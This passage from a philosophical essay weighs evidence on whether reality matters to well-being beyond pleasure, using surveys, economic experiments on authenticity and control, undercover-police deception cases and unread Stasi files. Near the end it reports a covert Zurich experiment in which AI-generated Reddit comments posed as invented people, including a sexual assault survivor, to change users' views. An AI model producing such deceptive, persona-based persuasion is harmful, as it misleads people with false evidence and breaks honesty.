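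Weijers surveyed students in a classroom, while Rowland surveyed online workers years later with a different text, and "vastly" doesn't specify an amount. But a difference of 45 percentage points is far too large to be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32 to 58), and it goes in the direction we would expect if many people value reality but would give it up for enough pleasure. A survey that raised the machine's pleasure in five or six steps could show how much pleasure most of them would require.

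### Blame and pity

Moral judgements may also affect these comparisons. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), are among the philosophers who think that irrelevant factors distort our intuitions about the machine, and moral concerns are an obvious candidate. People may refuse Nozick's machine because they feel responsible for their families. In Kagan's version, we may be angry with the wife and the business partner, and mistake that anger for a judgement about how the husband's life went.

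Buscicchi raises this point against the businessman case. Nozick's neuropsychologists and friendly aliens mean well, while nearly everyone around the businessman is using him. We also know that he is being deceived, and he doesn't. Deceived people usually suffer when they find out, and it is hard to believe that he never suspected anything. Some readers may conclude that he was not very intelligent and rate his life lower for that reason.

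We can test whether blame explains the whole reaction by considering a case in which nobody is to blame. A mathematician is proud of her most famous proof, which contains a fatal error that nobody ever notices. Nobody has lied to her or used her. Her life still seems a little worse than that of a mathematician whose proof was correct, so blame can't be the whole explanation. The reaction is much weaker than in the businessman's case, though. This could be because blame contributed to the reaction in his case, or because a loveless marriage is a greater loss than a faulty proof.

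Lin's Bill has no villains in his life either, and Rowland's Boris picks his own future. Somebody has been moving Boris in and out of a machine without telling him, which is morally questionable, but this will stop no matter which life he chooses. The moral objection is therefore a good reason to rely less on the businessman case, but a much weaker reason to discount the other comparisons.

### What reality is supposed to add

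Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau object to the comparisons differently in *Well-Being: Reality's Role* (2016). They argue that the objection from two mentally identical lives fails once we ask what role reality is supposed to play in making a life go well. The question is fair because people who agree that Adam's life is better than Bill's may disagree about why.

Reality might be a separate good that adds to a life's value on top of its pleasure. Or it might multiply the value of pleasure taken in real things. Fred Feldman has proposed a theory of the second kind, on which a pleasure's value depends partly on whether its object is true. He presents it as a form of hedonism, though Lin and others doubt that it is one.

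For pleasant lives, both ideas favour Adam. Suppose a life contains 10 units of pleasure, and reality either adds 3 units or multiplies the value by 1.3. The real life is worth 13 either way. But if the life contains 10 units of misery, the bonus makes the real version less bad (−7 instead of −10), while the multiplier makes it worse (−13). Rowland's survey can't distinguish between these views because it only covered a choice between two equally happy lives.

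Reversing Kagan's example raises a further problem. Suppose a businessman dies miserable, convinced that his family despised him, when in fact they loved him. Compare him with an equally miserable man whose family really did despise him. The second man had truer beliefs but worse relationships. Most people would probably think the mistaken man's life was at least a bit better. If so, they care more about his being loved than about his being right.

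This suggests that "contact with reality" combines several goods, though it doesn't make the value of reality incoherent. Bill lacks all of these goods in Lin's comparison, so we can't tell which of them explains our reaction.

It may also matter whether we are judging the person or the life. Kagan himself suggested that the betrayals might make the businessman's life go worse without making the man any worse off, since they never affected him. Stevenson treats how someone is doing and how their life is going as two dimensions of well-being. A person who accepts a distinction like this could agree with nearly everything in the comparison and still say that the businessman was doing fine.

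### Is the deceived man happy?

Ordinary people also seem to make this kind of distinction. The philosopher Dan Haybron ran informal surveys about a man who thinks everything in his life is going well when it is going catastrophically badly. According to *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009), respondents said the man was happy but lacked well-being. In *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*, Haybron cautiously concluded that hedonism about well-being is probably not a majority view, and that answers depend heavily on subtle differences in wording.

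Kneer and Haybron (2024) tested this more systematically in *Happiness and well-being*. In two of their studies, participants read about a man who feels cheerful and satisfied only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated him before and after they learned about the deception. The rating terms varied by study and included "happy", "doing well" and "enviable life".

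For about two thirds of participants, facts outside the man's mind made no difference to whether they judged him "happy". This is more striking because telling people a shocking fact and then repeating the question invites them to change their answer. The shocking fact had substantially more effect on judgments of "doing well", "good life" and "enviable life", but even for those terms, how the man felt mattered far more than what was true.

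People give the deceived man lower ratings for how well he is doing, so hedonists can't easily say that people see nothing wrong with his situation beyond its risks. But the ratings don't support the view that the deception ruins his life either. They fit Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism, the view that reality counts for something but pleasure counts for more, better than either extreme.

The choice of words also affects how much moral judgments influence people's answers. In an older study by Sven Nyholm, people called a doctor happy when he worked in a field hospital in Africa, but not when he worked in a Nazi death camp, although his feelings were the same in both stories. One explanation is that people don't believe a death camp doctor could feel fulfilled.

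Kneer and Haybron's follow-up, *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, used wrongdoing that is easier to live with. Its 283 participants compared pairs of equally cheerful people, such as a slave owner and a doctor in the American South of the early 1800s. Roughly three quarters thought the wrongdoers were just as happy as the good characters and doing just as well, but only a small minority thought they had an equally *good life*. Asking whether the deceived businessman had a good life may therefore pick up moral judgements that asking whether he was doing well would mostly leave out. However, the businessman is a victim, not a wrongdoer, and being wronged may not affect ratings in the same way as doing wrong.

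*The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, 2024) is the best source of numbers on how happiness compares with other things, although nobody in its stories is deceived. Each of 1,253 participants read one story about Richard, a painter, investor or footballer. The stories varied how happy he was, how much he achieved, or whether he had wanted that career, while holding the other two fixed. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well his life went for him.

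| What varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Achievement | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| Getting what he wanted | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

Each person saw only one version of Richard, which avoids the freebie problem because nobody could choose achievement as an extra that involved no loss of pleasure. The difference between low and high achievement was still 1.3 points, even though the stories said he was happy either way. This suggests that people give weight to something besides pleasure, though some may have doubted that an unsuccessful Richard could really be so happy.

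Happiness made a much larger difference, 2.8 points. In a further study of 1,128 people, Bronsteen and colleagues compared happiness with achievement directly. Happy characters who had achieved little scored 5.02 on average, and unhappy ones who had achieved great things scored 3.89. The researchers warn that they can't be sure the happy characters were as happy as the successful ones were successful, so the gap doesn't show how much achievement is worth a given amount of happiness.

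Most of happiness's advantage over achievement comes from the bottom of the scale. Going from sad to neutral raised Richard's rating by 1.9 points, but going from neutral to happy raised it by only 0.9, barely more than the 0.8 from going from average to great achievement. The 7-point limit may have reduced the differences between ratings at the top. But Bronsteen and colleagues suggest that the pattern could be real, and that people may think happiness matters most to someone who is miserable, while other things count for relatively more once a person is comfortable.

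## Experiments in which choices have real consequences

Nobody gained or lost anything from how participants answered the questions about Boris or Richard. Economists tend to distrust such answers and prefer choices that cost somebody money or deliver a real object. Since they can't offer anyone an experience machine, they offer smaller things, such as a book with a handwritten note that might be forged, or the right to make a decision that somebody else would otherwise make. These matter much less than a lifetime of bliss, but participants don't have to imagine any technology, so nobody refuses because a machine might break down.

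### Books with forged notes

Economists usually judge what is good for people by revealed preference, which counts A as better for someone than B if she would choose A over B. This method doesn't help when she will never find out which of the two she got. *Red or Blue Pill?* (2023), the plan the economists Gonzalo Arrieta and Lukas Bolte registered for their experiment, gives the example of a taxpayer whose money may go to a cause he likes or one he dislikes. If he picks the cause himself, he knows where the money went, so his choice can't show what the outcome would be worth to him if he didn't know it.

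Arrieta and Bolte get around this by having somebody else choose. They planned to recruit 1,500 people on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, to make decisions for another participant called Alex. Alex will receive one of two sets of books by well-known economists, each containing Paul Milgrom's *Discovering Prices* and Al Roth's *Who Gets What and Why?* One set has original notes that their authors wrote to Alex by hand, and the other has fake notes. Participants know that Alex strictly prefers the originals. Once he has the books, nobody, including Alex, can tell which set he received.

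Alex also gets a surprise bonus, and participants decide how much of it he should give up for the original notes. They make twelve choices. In the first, the originals come with an extra dollar, and in the second, neither set comes with money. After that, the fake notes come with a sum that rises in steps from $1 to $50. Someone who still picks the originals when the fakes come with $7, but switches at $10, thinks the originals are worth between $7 and $10 to Alex.

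If Alex won't find out which set he has, the second choice is between equally pleasant options, so it has the freebie problem. But in the later choices, giving him the originals reduces his bonus. The near-hedonist who gave reality a 5% chance of mattering would soon stop choosing them. Even if she thought the originals would be worth $20 to Alex if reality matters, she should give up at most $1 of his bonus for them (5% of $20).

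Each participant goes through the list twice, once for a case in which Alex will learn which books he got and once for a case in which he never will. Comparing the two prices shows what she thinks matters for him. In the table below, the prices are invented to show how the views differ, and the percentages come from Arrieta and Bolte's *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*.

| View of what is good for Alex | Price if he will find out | Price if he won't | Share of participants |
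|---|---|---|---|
| Only what he actually gets matters | $8 | $8 | 42% |
| Only what he believes matters | $8 | $0 | 22% |
| Both matter | $8 | $5 | 29% |

The remaining 7% fit none of these descriptions. In total, 71% (the top and bottom rows combined) gave weight to something Alex would never experience. About half (51%) gave weight to his beliefs.

The plan also assigned 1,000 of the 1,500 participants to versions that varied how confident Alex was that he had the originals. This separates the value participants place on Alex getting what he wants from the value they place on his being right about it. Suppose a participant thinks that original notes are worth $6 to Alex, and that an accurate belief about them is worth another $2. If Alex is nearly sure that he has the originals, giving him the originals also makes him right, so she should give up $8 of his bonus. If he is nearly sure that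 he has the fakes, giving him the originals makes him wrong, so she should give up only $4. According to Arrieta and Bolte, the average participant valued accurate beliefs.

### What the notes add to the surveys

Alex doesn't own either set of books yet, so there is no present life to preserve, and nobody has to leave a family or enter a tank. If he is wrong about the notes, he will never find out. Because the money comes out of his own bonus, participants are weighing two things that might be good for him. The hypothetical surveys about deceived people had some of these features, but none of them asked anyone to give up real money for a truth that the deceived person would never learn.

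The 22% is therefore a better estimate of how many people hold a mental-state theory than the number who choose an experience machine, some of whom may simply value bliss more than reality. Someone who won't give up a dollar for notes that Alex wants, on the grounds that he'll never know, is much closer to thinking that only experiences count. (She might still think that reality is worth 50 cents.)

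The 42% is harder to take at face value. It would be odd for original notes to be worth exactly as much to Alex whether or not he finds out, since he would presumably be disappointed to learn that his personal note from Al Roth was a forgery. Some participants may believe this, but giving the same answers to the same list twice is also the easiest way to finish the survey. Arrieta and Bolte used comprehension questions, and planned to ask participants for their reasons and have human coders judge whether they had understood the task, which should catch some of the inattentive participants. Others may not have accepted the premise that nobody can ever tell, since Alex could email Roth and ask. A participant who suspected this would pay for the originals to spare Alex a future disappointment, and would appear to care about reality for its own sake.

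The 29% who cared about both are more convincing, because they had to notice the difference between the two cases and respond to it.

A participant who has learned that Alex wants the originals may also feel that she ought to send them out of respect for his wishes, much as people carry out the wishes of the dead, without believing that they make his life go better. Handing someone a forgery may also seem dishonest, though less so than what the businessman's family did to him, because Alex knows that his notes might be fake.

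Even if participants have Alex's good in mind, the result doesn't fully support Nozick. Alex always wants the originals, so someone who thinks people's lives go well when they get what they want would pay for them too, without valuing reality as such. The finding about accurate beliefs is better evidence for Nozick's view, because Alex has expressed a preference about the notes but not about being right.

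In one of the extra questions in the plan, the government taxes John $100 to help flood victims. John dislikes taxes and never learns about the flood, but he would gladly have given the money if he had known. Participants have to say whether the tax makes him better or worse off. Anyone who answers "better off" is counting a wish that John would have had but never formed. It seems a stretch to call this getting what he wants, and hardly any theory of well-being accounts for it easily.

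The most obvious limitation is that a forged dedication involves much lower stakes than a forged marriage. People might value authentic handwriting the way they value a celebrity's old guitar, and have quite different views about friendship or work. Or they might be willing to give up $5 for a real note and far more for a real friend. We can't infer from the prices how much people would give up for authenticity when the stakes are higher.

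### Choosing for somebody else

Arrieta and Bolte assume that people choose for Alex as they would for themselves. *Behavioral Economic Phenomena in Decision-Making for Others* gives this some support. In a series of well-known tests, including anchoring and the endowment effect, decisions for others were mostly statistically indistinguishable from decisions for oneself. One exception was that people were willing to pay more on someone else's behalf, so the dollar amounts in the experiment with the books may be too high. This matters less for sorting people into types, because if a participant inflates both of her prices by a third, equal prices stay equal and a price of zero stays zero.

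The results on Boris suggest an error in the other direction. Weijers's students were more willing to choose the machine for a stranger than for themselves, so people may care more about whether their own notes are real than whether Alex's are.

Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026), in *I Choose For You*, raise a more basic problem. If choosing for another person costs the chooser nothing, the payment motivates her only to the extent that she cares what happens to him, so a selfish participant can choose at random. In their alternative, the chooser divides a sum of money between herself and something for the other person, such as a lottery ticket whose prizes grow with the amount she gives up. The better she thinks the ticket is, the more she should be willing to give up. On average, their participants were more risk-averse and more impatient when choosing for others, and the method identified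 selfish people whom the usual method often misses.

We could run the experiment with the books this way and make participants pay for the original notes themselves. But then a participant might offer little either because she thinks authenticity does Alex little good or because she doesn't want to spend her money on him. Taking the money from Alex's bonus seems the better design for studying what is good for him, even if it fails to screen out some indifferent participants.

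People may also be projecting their own values onto Alex's life. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) let some participants decide which immediate or delayed payments others could choose from. These participants often removed the impatient options, even though they could have given advice instead, and believed that removing them helped. They acted as if they wanted others to live up to their own aspirations, and were not removing temptations that they wished they could resist themselves. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) also found that interveners' own preferences predicted their interventions far better than their beliefs did. Beliefs would have had to differ by about 48 percentage points to make up for a difference in preference.

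Arrieta and Bolte partly avoid this problem because participants know that Alex wants the originals. But participants still have to decide how many dollars that wish is worth, and someone who values authenticity will probably decide it is worth a lot. This may not matter much for an argument about intuitions, since people's own values are part of what they think is good for a person.

### Paying to stay in control

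Nozick objected that his machines live our lives for us, which is a complaint about control as much as about truth. Economists have measured what people will pay for control, most carefully in Bartling, Fehr and Herz's *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). Control is usually useful, which makes it hard to tell whether people also value it for its own sake. A manager who refuses to delegate may simply think that her staff will do a worse job, so measuring the intrinsic value she places on being in charge requires subtracting its other benefits to her.

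The participants in the experiment, mostly students in Zurich, played in pairs. One player, the principal, starts with the right to run a project. The other, the agent, prefers a slightly different version of it. Whoever is in charge picks the version and decides how much effort to put in. Each unit of effort raises the chance of success by one percentage point, and effort costs points that the experimenters later convert into money.

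The principal names the minimum effort she requires to delegate to the agent, without knowing how much effort he has chosen. If his choice meets her minimum, he takes over, and otherwise she stays in charge. She therefore has no reason to guess how hard he will work. Her best strategy is to name the effort at which she would be equally happy delegating or staying in charge.

In one of the ten games, the principal gets 220 points if the project succeeds with her version and 190 if it succeeds with the agent's. If it fails, she gets 100 with either version. If she stays in charge, she maximises her average earnings by choosing an effort of 60, which costs her 36 points. If the agent takes over, he pays for his own effort.

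| Who decides | Chance of success | Principal gets if it succeeds | Principal gets if it fails | Her average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal, effort 60 | 60% | 184 | 64 | 136 |
| Agent, effort 40 | 40% | 190 | 100 | 136 |
| Agent, effort 65 | 65% | 190 | 100 | 158.5 |

A principal who cared only about her average earnings would set the minimum effort at 40. Suppose she sets it at 65. She would then turn away an agent who offers an effort of 60, although he would earn her 154 points on average and she would earn only 136 by staying in charge. An agent who just met her minimum would earn her 158.5 points on average, so the premium she puts on control is 158.5 − 136 = 22.5 points, or 1.35 Swiss francs. That is about 17% of her earnings from staying in charge, about the same as the average premium that Bartling and colleagues found.

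A principal might dislike risk or care how much the agent earns, so the researchers didn't calculate the value of the decision right from averages like these. In a later part of the experiment, they turned each principal's choices into pairs of lotteries, one for staying in charge and one for delegating at her minimum. They didn't tell her where the lotteries came from, and they kept the same consequences for another participant. For each lottery, she stated the smallest certain payment she would accept instead. The computer then made a random offer. She received the offer if it was at least as high as her stated amount and otherwise played the lottery, so it was in her interest to be honest. In the game, she had treated the two lotteries as equally good. If she now demanded more for the delegation lottery, the difference was what the decision right itself was worth to her.

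This is an ingenious way to rule out risk aversion, generosity and pessimism about the agent as explanations. Bartling and colleagues also measured each participant's loss aversion and illusion of control, the tendency to think one can influence chance events. They showed principals the consequences of their choices and let them revise those choices, which should have removed some simple mistakes.

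But the principal always starts with the decision right, so her reluctance to hand it over could be partly the same attachment to the status quo that complicates Nozick's question. In Angst and Borowiecki's experiment with 130 people (*Delegation and motivation*, 2013), agents didn't welcome being given a decision and found it rather burdensome. Status quo bias could explain both the principal's reluctance to give up control and the agents' reluctance to take it. The two games differ in other ways, though, and a decision that a boss passes down may feel more like extra work than like freedom.

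David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler avoided this problem in *The Control Premium* (2014) by giving nobody a starting position. Participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They also separately estimated each person's chances. Based on those estimates, they would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

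Overconfidence is the obvious alternative explanation, and asking participants separately about their beliefs accounts for much of it. But some participants might have expected to beat their partner and been too modest to say so, in which case their bets would look like a preference for control. Answering correctly oneself is also more satisfying than having someone else do it, so a participant may bet on herself for the chance to feel proud.

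The quiz has nothing to do with power over others, since the partner doesn't give anyone orders. This fits the results of Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux's *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020). They ran experiments in France and Japan to separate the desires for power, independence from other people and self-reliance. Participants in both countries paid to hold control, and the researchers were surprised to find that self-reliance was the only significant motive in either. This result is fairly favourable to Nozick, whose complaint is also about self-reliance and has little to do with power over others or independence from them.

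### A mistaken belief that one is in control

In all these experiments on control, people know whether they have it. The principal knows whether she has kept the project, and the quiz player knows whose answer she has bet on. The experiments therefore can't show whether control matters to people who wrongly believe they have it, as everyone in the steered country does.

A hedonist can accept all the premiums. Being in charge is pleasant and watching someone else make your decisions is irritating, so people will pay to stay in charge. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) shows that this is a serious problem for economists, because when choosing itself makes people feel guilty, proud or anxious, their choices are an unreliable guide to how well off the results leave them. A principal who pays 17% to stay in charge may be paying for a feeling, and she would have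 the same feeling without paying if she falsely believed she was in charge.

Bernheim and colleagues deal with the problem by describing what people consume in terms of the sensations it produces. This is sensible if the aim is to separate the pleasure of choosing from the pleasure of what one gets. But it can't settle whether an undetected loss of control is bad for someone, because it treats two people with identical sensations as consuming the same thing, which comes close to assuming a mental-state theory of well-being.

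A better test would combine the quiz with the books. Alex answers some questions for money, and strongly prefers that his own answers determine his earnings. The experimenters use either his answers or a computer's, which are right just as often. He will believe for the rest of his life that his own answers counted. Other participants then use the same list of prices to decide how much of his bonus he should give up to make that belief true. If they gave up nothing, the premiums that people pay for control would seem to be payments for the feeling of control. If they gave up nearly as much as they do when Alex will find out whose answers were used, that would be evidence that people think real control is good for a person even if he can't tell the difference.

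Neither Arrieta and Bolte nor the researchers who measured control premiums ran this experiment. It would be cheap to run, though participants might misjudge how much Alex values control. Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) compared how willing men and women were to let another participant, Pat, choose for them. Other people expected gaps of 11 and 12 percentage points between the sexes in the two versions of the task, but the actual gaps were 0.3 and 5.4 points.

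## People who found out that part of their life had been arranged

The participants who priced Alex's notes were judging a small falsehood in someone else's life, but some people have discovered a large one in their own and have told a court, a public inquiry or researchers how they feel about it. Unlike someone in an experience machine, they had real homes and jobs, and most of what they believed about their lives was true. Their situation is therefore closer to that of the residents of the steered country than the situation of anyone in the surveys.

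### Years with an undercover officer

In autumn 2003 Kate Wilson, an environmental campaigner who had just moved to Nottingham, met a man who called himself Mark Stone. He wrote her poetry, took her on holidays and taught her to drive his van. They moved into a shared house, where he built a four-poster bed out of scaffolding. Her family treated him as her partner. They planned protests together, and she saw their shared politics as fundamental to the relationship. The sexual relationship ended when she moved to Barcelona in February 2005, but they stayed close.

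"Stone" was Mark Kennedy, a married police officer with children, whose superiors had sent him to gather intelligence on activists. Wilson found out in October 2010. She took her case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert surveillance. Its judges (Boyd, Zellick and Lieven, 2021) described the relationship as "deep, close, loving and affectionate", at least on her side.

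They quote from logs in which police officers discussed ordinary parts of Wilson's life. Kennedy's cover officer, who supervised him day to day, asked him whether going to her family's drinks party was a good idea. A manager approved up to £80 for a used mountain bike so that she could cycle around Dublin with Kennedy, partly to "reinforce bond/relationship". He later said he hadn't meant a sexual one. Wilson was reluctant to go to Dublin. The cover officer told Kennedy not to pressure her, but Kennedy persuaded her to go, and both were arrested there. In 2006, officers wrote that the operation had used her "reputation, knowledge, energy and contacts" to raise Kennedy's standing.

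The cover officer and the manager denied knowing that the relationship was sexual. The police nevertheless admitted that by deceiving her into it, Kennedy had subjected her to inhuman and degrading treatment, which the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits. The police agreed to pay her £225,971.96, according to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Remedy Order* (2022).

Wilson told the tribunal that the discovery had turned her life upside down. She felt that Kennedy had cynically used and sexually violated her, and described fear, paranoia, confusion and grief that still affected her more than ten years later.

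Donna McLean gave evidence in February 2026 to the Undercover Policing Inquiry, a judge-led public inquiry covering England and Wales. The account here comes from Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *UCPI Daily Report, 24 Feb 2026* (2026), which is openly hostile to the police but quotes her at length. McLean, who worked in mental health and homelessness services and wasn't a political activist, met "Carlo Neri" at a demonstration in September 2002. By New Year they were living together and engaged. He was Carlo Soracchi, an undercover officer who already had a wife and son. (He admits the relationship but denies proposing, and disputes many other details.)

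McLean learned the truth in 2015. She told the inquiry that "someone with a dual identity has created a dual life for you". One is the life she lived while she believed in the relationship, and the other is that life as she sees it when she looks back. Her relatives are still working out which of the things they did together were Soracchi's idea.

McLean was suffering well before she knew who Soracchi was. To prepare for his departure, he pretended to have a breakdown. McLean says he told her that his father had sexually abused his sister, but Soracchi denies saying this. She spent months supporting him, and her own mental state became increasingly fragile. A hedonist would object to this part of the deception even if McLean had never discovered it.

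Learning the truth can change the meaning of small memories as well as large ones. In *Mark Cassidy undercover*, Alison remembers that the man she lived with for five years, supposedly a joiner, took a long time to fit their kitchen and struggled with the router. She later realised he had struggled because he was a police officer. She had also believed him when he said he loved her, and had felt it would be needlessly self-destructive to believe anything else.

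People don't necessarily reject everything from the period, though. In *First statement of 'Madeleine'* (2021), Madeleine, whom an undercover officer deceived into a short relationship in 1979, comments on old police reports about her branch of the Socialist Workers Party. One report covers a meeting held the week before a party picnic in Epping Forest, and she still remembers the picnic as "a lot of fun". Another records that she had found a part-time job as a school art assistant for £25 a week, and she calls this a gross invasion of her privacy. The picnic was what it seemed to be, even though someone was reporting on the branch. This is only one witness's remark, but it suggests that people revise their view of only the parts of their past that the deception touched.

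### The unread Stasi files

Many East Germans had a chance to make similar discoveries and turned it down. By 1989 the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and 200,000 unofficial informants. Besides watching people, it secretly kept some of them from travelling, going to university or following the careers they wanted.

Roland Jahn, a dissident who later ran the archive of Stasi files, learned from his own file that he had lost his university place because of a tutor's spy report. His lawyer, whom he had considered a friend, was also an informant. Jahn said knowing this helped him "to retrieve the life that had been stolen from me".

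Hertwig and Ellerbrock (2022), in *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation*, studied people who chose not to see their Stasi files. A law passed at the end of 1991 let people see their files, and nearly 2.17 million had applied by the end of 2020. The archive found nothing for about two fifths of them. In a representative survey of 2,317 people who had lived in East Germany as adults, 973 thought the Stasi might have kept a file on them, but only 277 of them (28%) had applied to see it.

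Hertwig and Ellerbrock estimate that there would have been about 5.25 million applications if everyone who suspected there was a file on them had asked to see it. About 1.76 million of the actual applications came from the East, a third of that estimate and fairly close to the survey result.

Unlike the survey respondents who considered Boris's future, these people were making a real choice about their own lives. It is tempting to count the other 72% as votes for a comfortable illusion. To find out why people stay away from their files, Hertwig and Ellerbrock surveyed 134 volunteers who thought they had one and hadn't applied. Each could choose several of fifteen reasons, including these:

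| Reason for not reading the file | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| The information is no longer relevant | 78.4% |
| A colleague might have been an informant | 58.2% |
| A friend or relative might have been an informant | 54.5% |
| It could become harder to trust people | 44.0% |
| Applying involves too much bureaucracy | 40.3% |
| The file would contain nothing new | 38.8% |
| The file might not be accurate | 29.1% |
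| Other people regretted reading theirs | 22.4% |

The most common reason people gave for not reading their files, that the information was irrelevant, is probably the least informative. Of the 105 people who gave it, only one gave no other reason, and 73 also mentioned that somebody close to them might have informed on them. In separate interviews with 22 other people, one man argued that his file couldn't change the past, but also that knowing who had informed on him could "haunt you for a lifetime". Another blamed the bureaucracy, but he had filled in the application more than once without sending it, and then explained that he didn't want to read who had betrayed him. He seemed to suspect his former partner.

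None of the people interviewed considered that the file might clear the person they suspected. This is odd if they were weighing the likely effects on their happiness, since learning that a sister was innocent would be a great relief. Hertwig and Ellerbrock suggest that people were trying to avoid the outcome they would regret most.

A hedonist can easily explain why someone would leave the file closed, because reading it might hurt and can't undo anything. But the choice doesn't show that people think reality is unimportant. By the time the archive opened, each friend had either informed or not. Reading the file would give someone a true belief about this, but it might also end a friendship that had since become genuine. Someone who cared a lot about real relationships and only a little about true beliefs could sensibly leave it closed.

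The people in these studies were also unusual. Most had responded to radio and newspaper interviews about the research, and none of the 22 reported severe abuse such as imprisonment. People the Stasi had treated worst may have been keener to find out who was responsible.

### Covert persuasion on Reddit

A more recent case involved AI, although on a much smaller scale. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The team wanted to see whether they could change people's minds, the software developer Simon Willison writes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion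 Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the AI's invented identities included a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

Posters can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The Decoder counts 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas, or one for every thirteen comments. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the AI's comments were three to six times more persuasive than humans'.

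In April 2025, the moderators of a Reddit forum told its users that researchers had secretly experimented on them with AI-generated comments. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) quotes the moderators' objection that people don't come there "to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented upon". Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer said the company was considering legal action. The researchers replied that their ethics committee had approved the project and that its benefits outweighed the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

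Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university at first stood by its approval, though the lead researcher received a warning. The university then said it would investigate and review how it assesses such studies, and that the researchers had decided not to publish their results.

The users who awarded deltas had got roughly what they came for, and presumably had no complaints until April. The announcement that month needn't have undermined every change of mind. If a comment had correctly pointed out a mistake in someone's statistics, the correction still held. But a poster who had been persuaded by the experiences of a sexual assault survivor was left with no reason for their new opinion, because the survivor didn't exist. They had been relying on false evidence since the day they read the comment, but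 only found out in April.

The persuaded users could tell us more about how they felt than moderators and lawyers can. It would be useful to know whether the people who gave the 137 deltas wanted to take them back, and whether that depended on what the comment had said.

### Nagel on betrayal

On a simple hedonist account, the deception in the police cases harmed the women by making them very unhappy when they discovered it. Until then they had been mostly happy, apart from episodes like the arrest in Dublin and Soracchi's feigned breakdown.

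In "Death" (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel criticised the idea that what you don't know can't hurt you. He thought the natural view is that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed, not that betrayal is bad merely because discovering it makes us unhappy.

The women's accounts fit Nagel's view. McLean's main complaint is that she never consented to a relationship with a police officer, and that the deception affected when she could choose to have children. Both were true before she found out. "Lisa", another woman Kennedy had deceived for years, was the person who exposed him. If the discovery were the only harm, Lisa would have been its immediate cause, yet it would be strange for Wilson to wish that Lisa had kept quiet.

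The hedonist can reply that Kennedy was still responsible, much as the person who lays a landmine is responsible for the explosion even if somebody else steps on it. On this view, a secret betrayal is dangerous but harms the victim only if it comes out. If a deception has a one in four chance of coming out, and this would reduce the victim's happiness by 100 units, a hedonist can count an expected loss of 25 units against starting it.

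That explains whom to blame, but not why the discovery hurts so much. The hedonist's best reply is to accept Nagel's order of explanation but deny that it proves anything. People are upset because they *think* betrayal is bad for them, and they could be wrong. A superstitious hotel guest might learn that the fourteenth floor, where she has been sleeping soundly, is really the thirteenth. She would be upset because she thinks it is bad to sleep on the thirteenth floor, even though nothing bad happened to her there.

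The comparison with the hotel guest is limited because she is wrong about cause and effect. She thinks the number brings bad luck, and we could show her the accident records. Wilson doesn't seem to be making that mistake. She knows roughly what the deception did and didn't cause, and still thinks it was bad. To say that Wilson is wrong, the hedonist needs something like Silverstein's account of conditioning to explain away her belief, and then has to answer Bramble's question about why our belief that pleasure is good should be exempt from the same explanation.

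Some of the distress is about the present and the future. Wilson learned that other undercover officers had been around her since 1998, and McLean found logins to her Facebook account from a town she had never visited. A hedonist can easily explain why this would frighten them, but would find it harder to explain Madeleine's anger about the £25 a week, because she read the report more than forty years later, after she had retired.

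Perhaps she was angry because the police had wronged her, without thinking that her life in 1977 had gone any worse. I think this is the hedonist's strongest reply, since a person can wrong somebody without making them worse off, as when a burglar tries a door and finds it locked. Witnesses at an inquiry into police misconduct naturally talk about wrongs, and nobody has much reason to ask them to separate the wrong from any harm to their well-being. The police's admission of degrading treatment doesn't settle this either, because it concerns Wilson's rights and dignity.

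We could try to separate the two by imagining a safe pill that erases only the discovery. If the distress were all that was bad for Wilson, the pill would be a complete cure. We don't know whether she would take it, but she started legal action in 2011 and pursued it for a decade, part of that time without a lawyer. McLean searched obsessively for Soracchi's real name. They may have wanted justice, or to protect other women, but neither behaved like someone who mainly wanted to stop thinking about what had happened. The East Germans who left their files closed made something closer to the opposite choice, so people seem to disagree about how much distress the truth is worth.

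### Who never finds out

All of this evidence comes from people who knew or suspected something was wrong. Kennedy had sexual relationships with at least ten women besides Wilson while undercover, and five of them gave statements to the tribunal. The others may have been just as distressed, may have wanted to forget him, or may not have thought it mattered much.

Some deceived women may still not know that their partner was an undercover police officer. The Justice Gap's *The uncertain future of the Spycops inquiry* describes an internal police report, probably from 2014 or 2015, that lists 24 allegations of sexual relationships against 19 undercover officers. The report also mentions several possible "victims" who were unaware that they had been involved with an officer. The police decided not to tell them. The inquiry has since identified seven more officers who had such relationships,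 and a campaign group for the women says 60 or more were deceived. One relationship came to light only after a member of the public saw another deceived woman testify in 2024.

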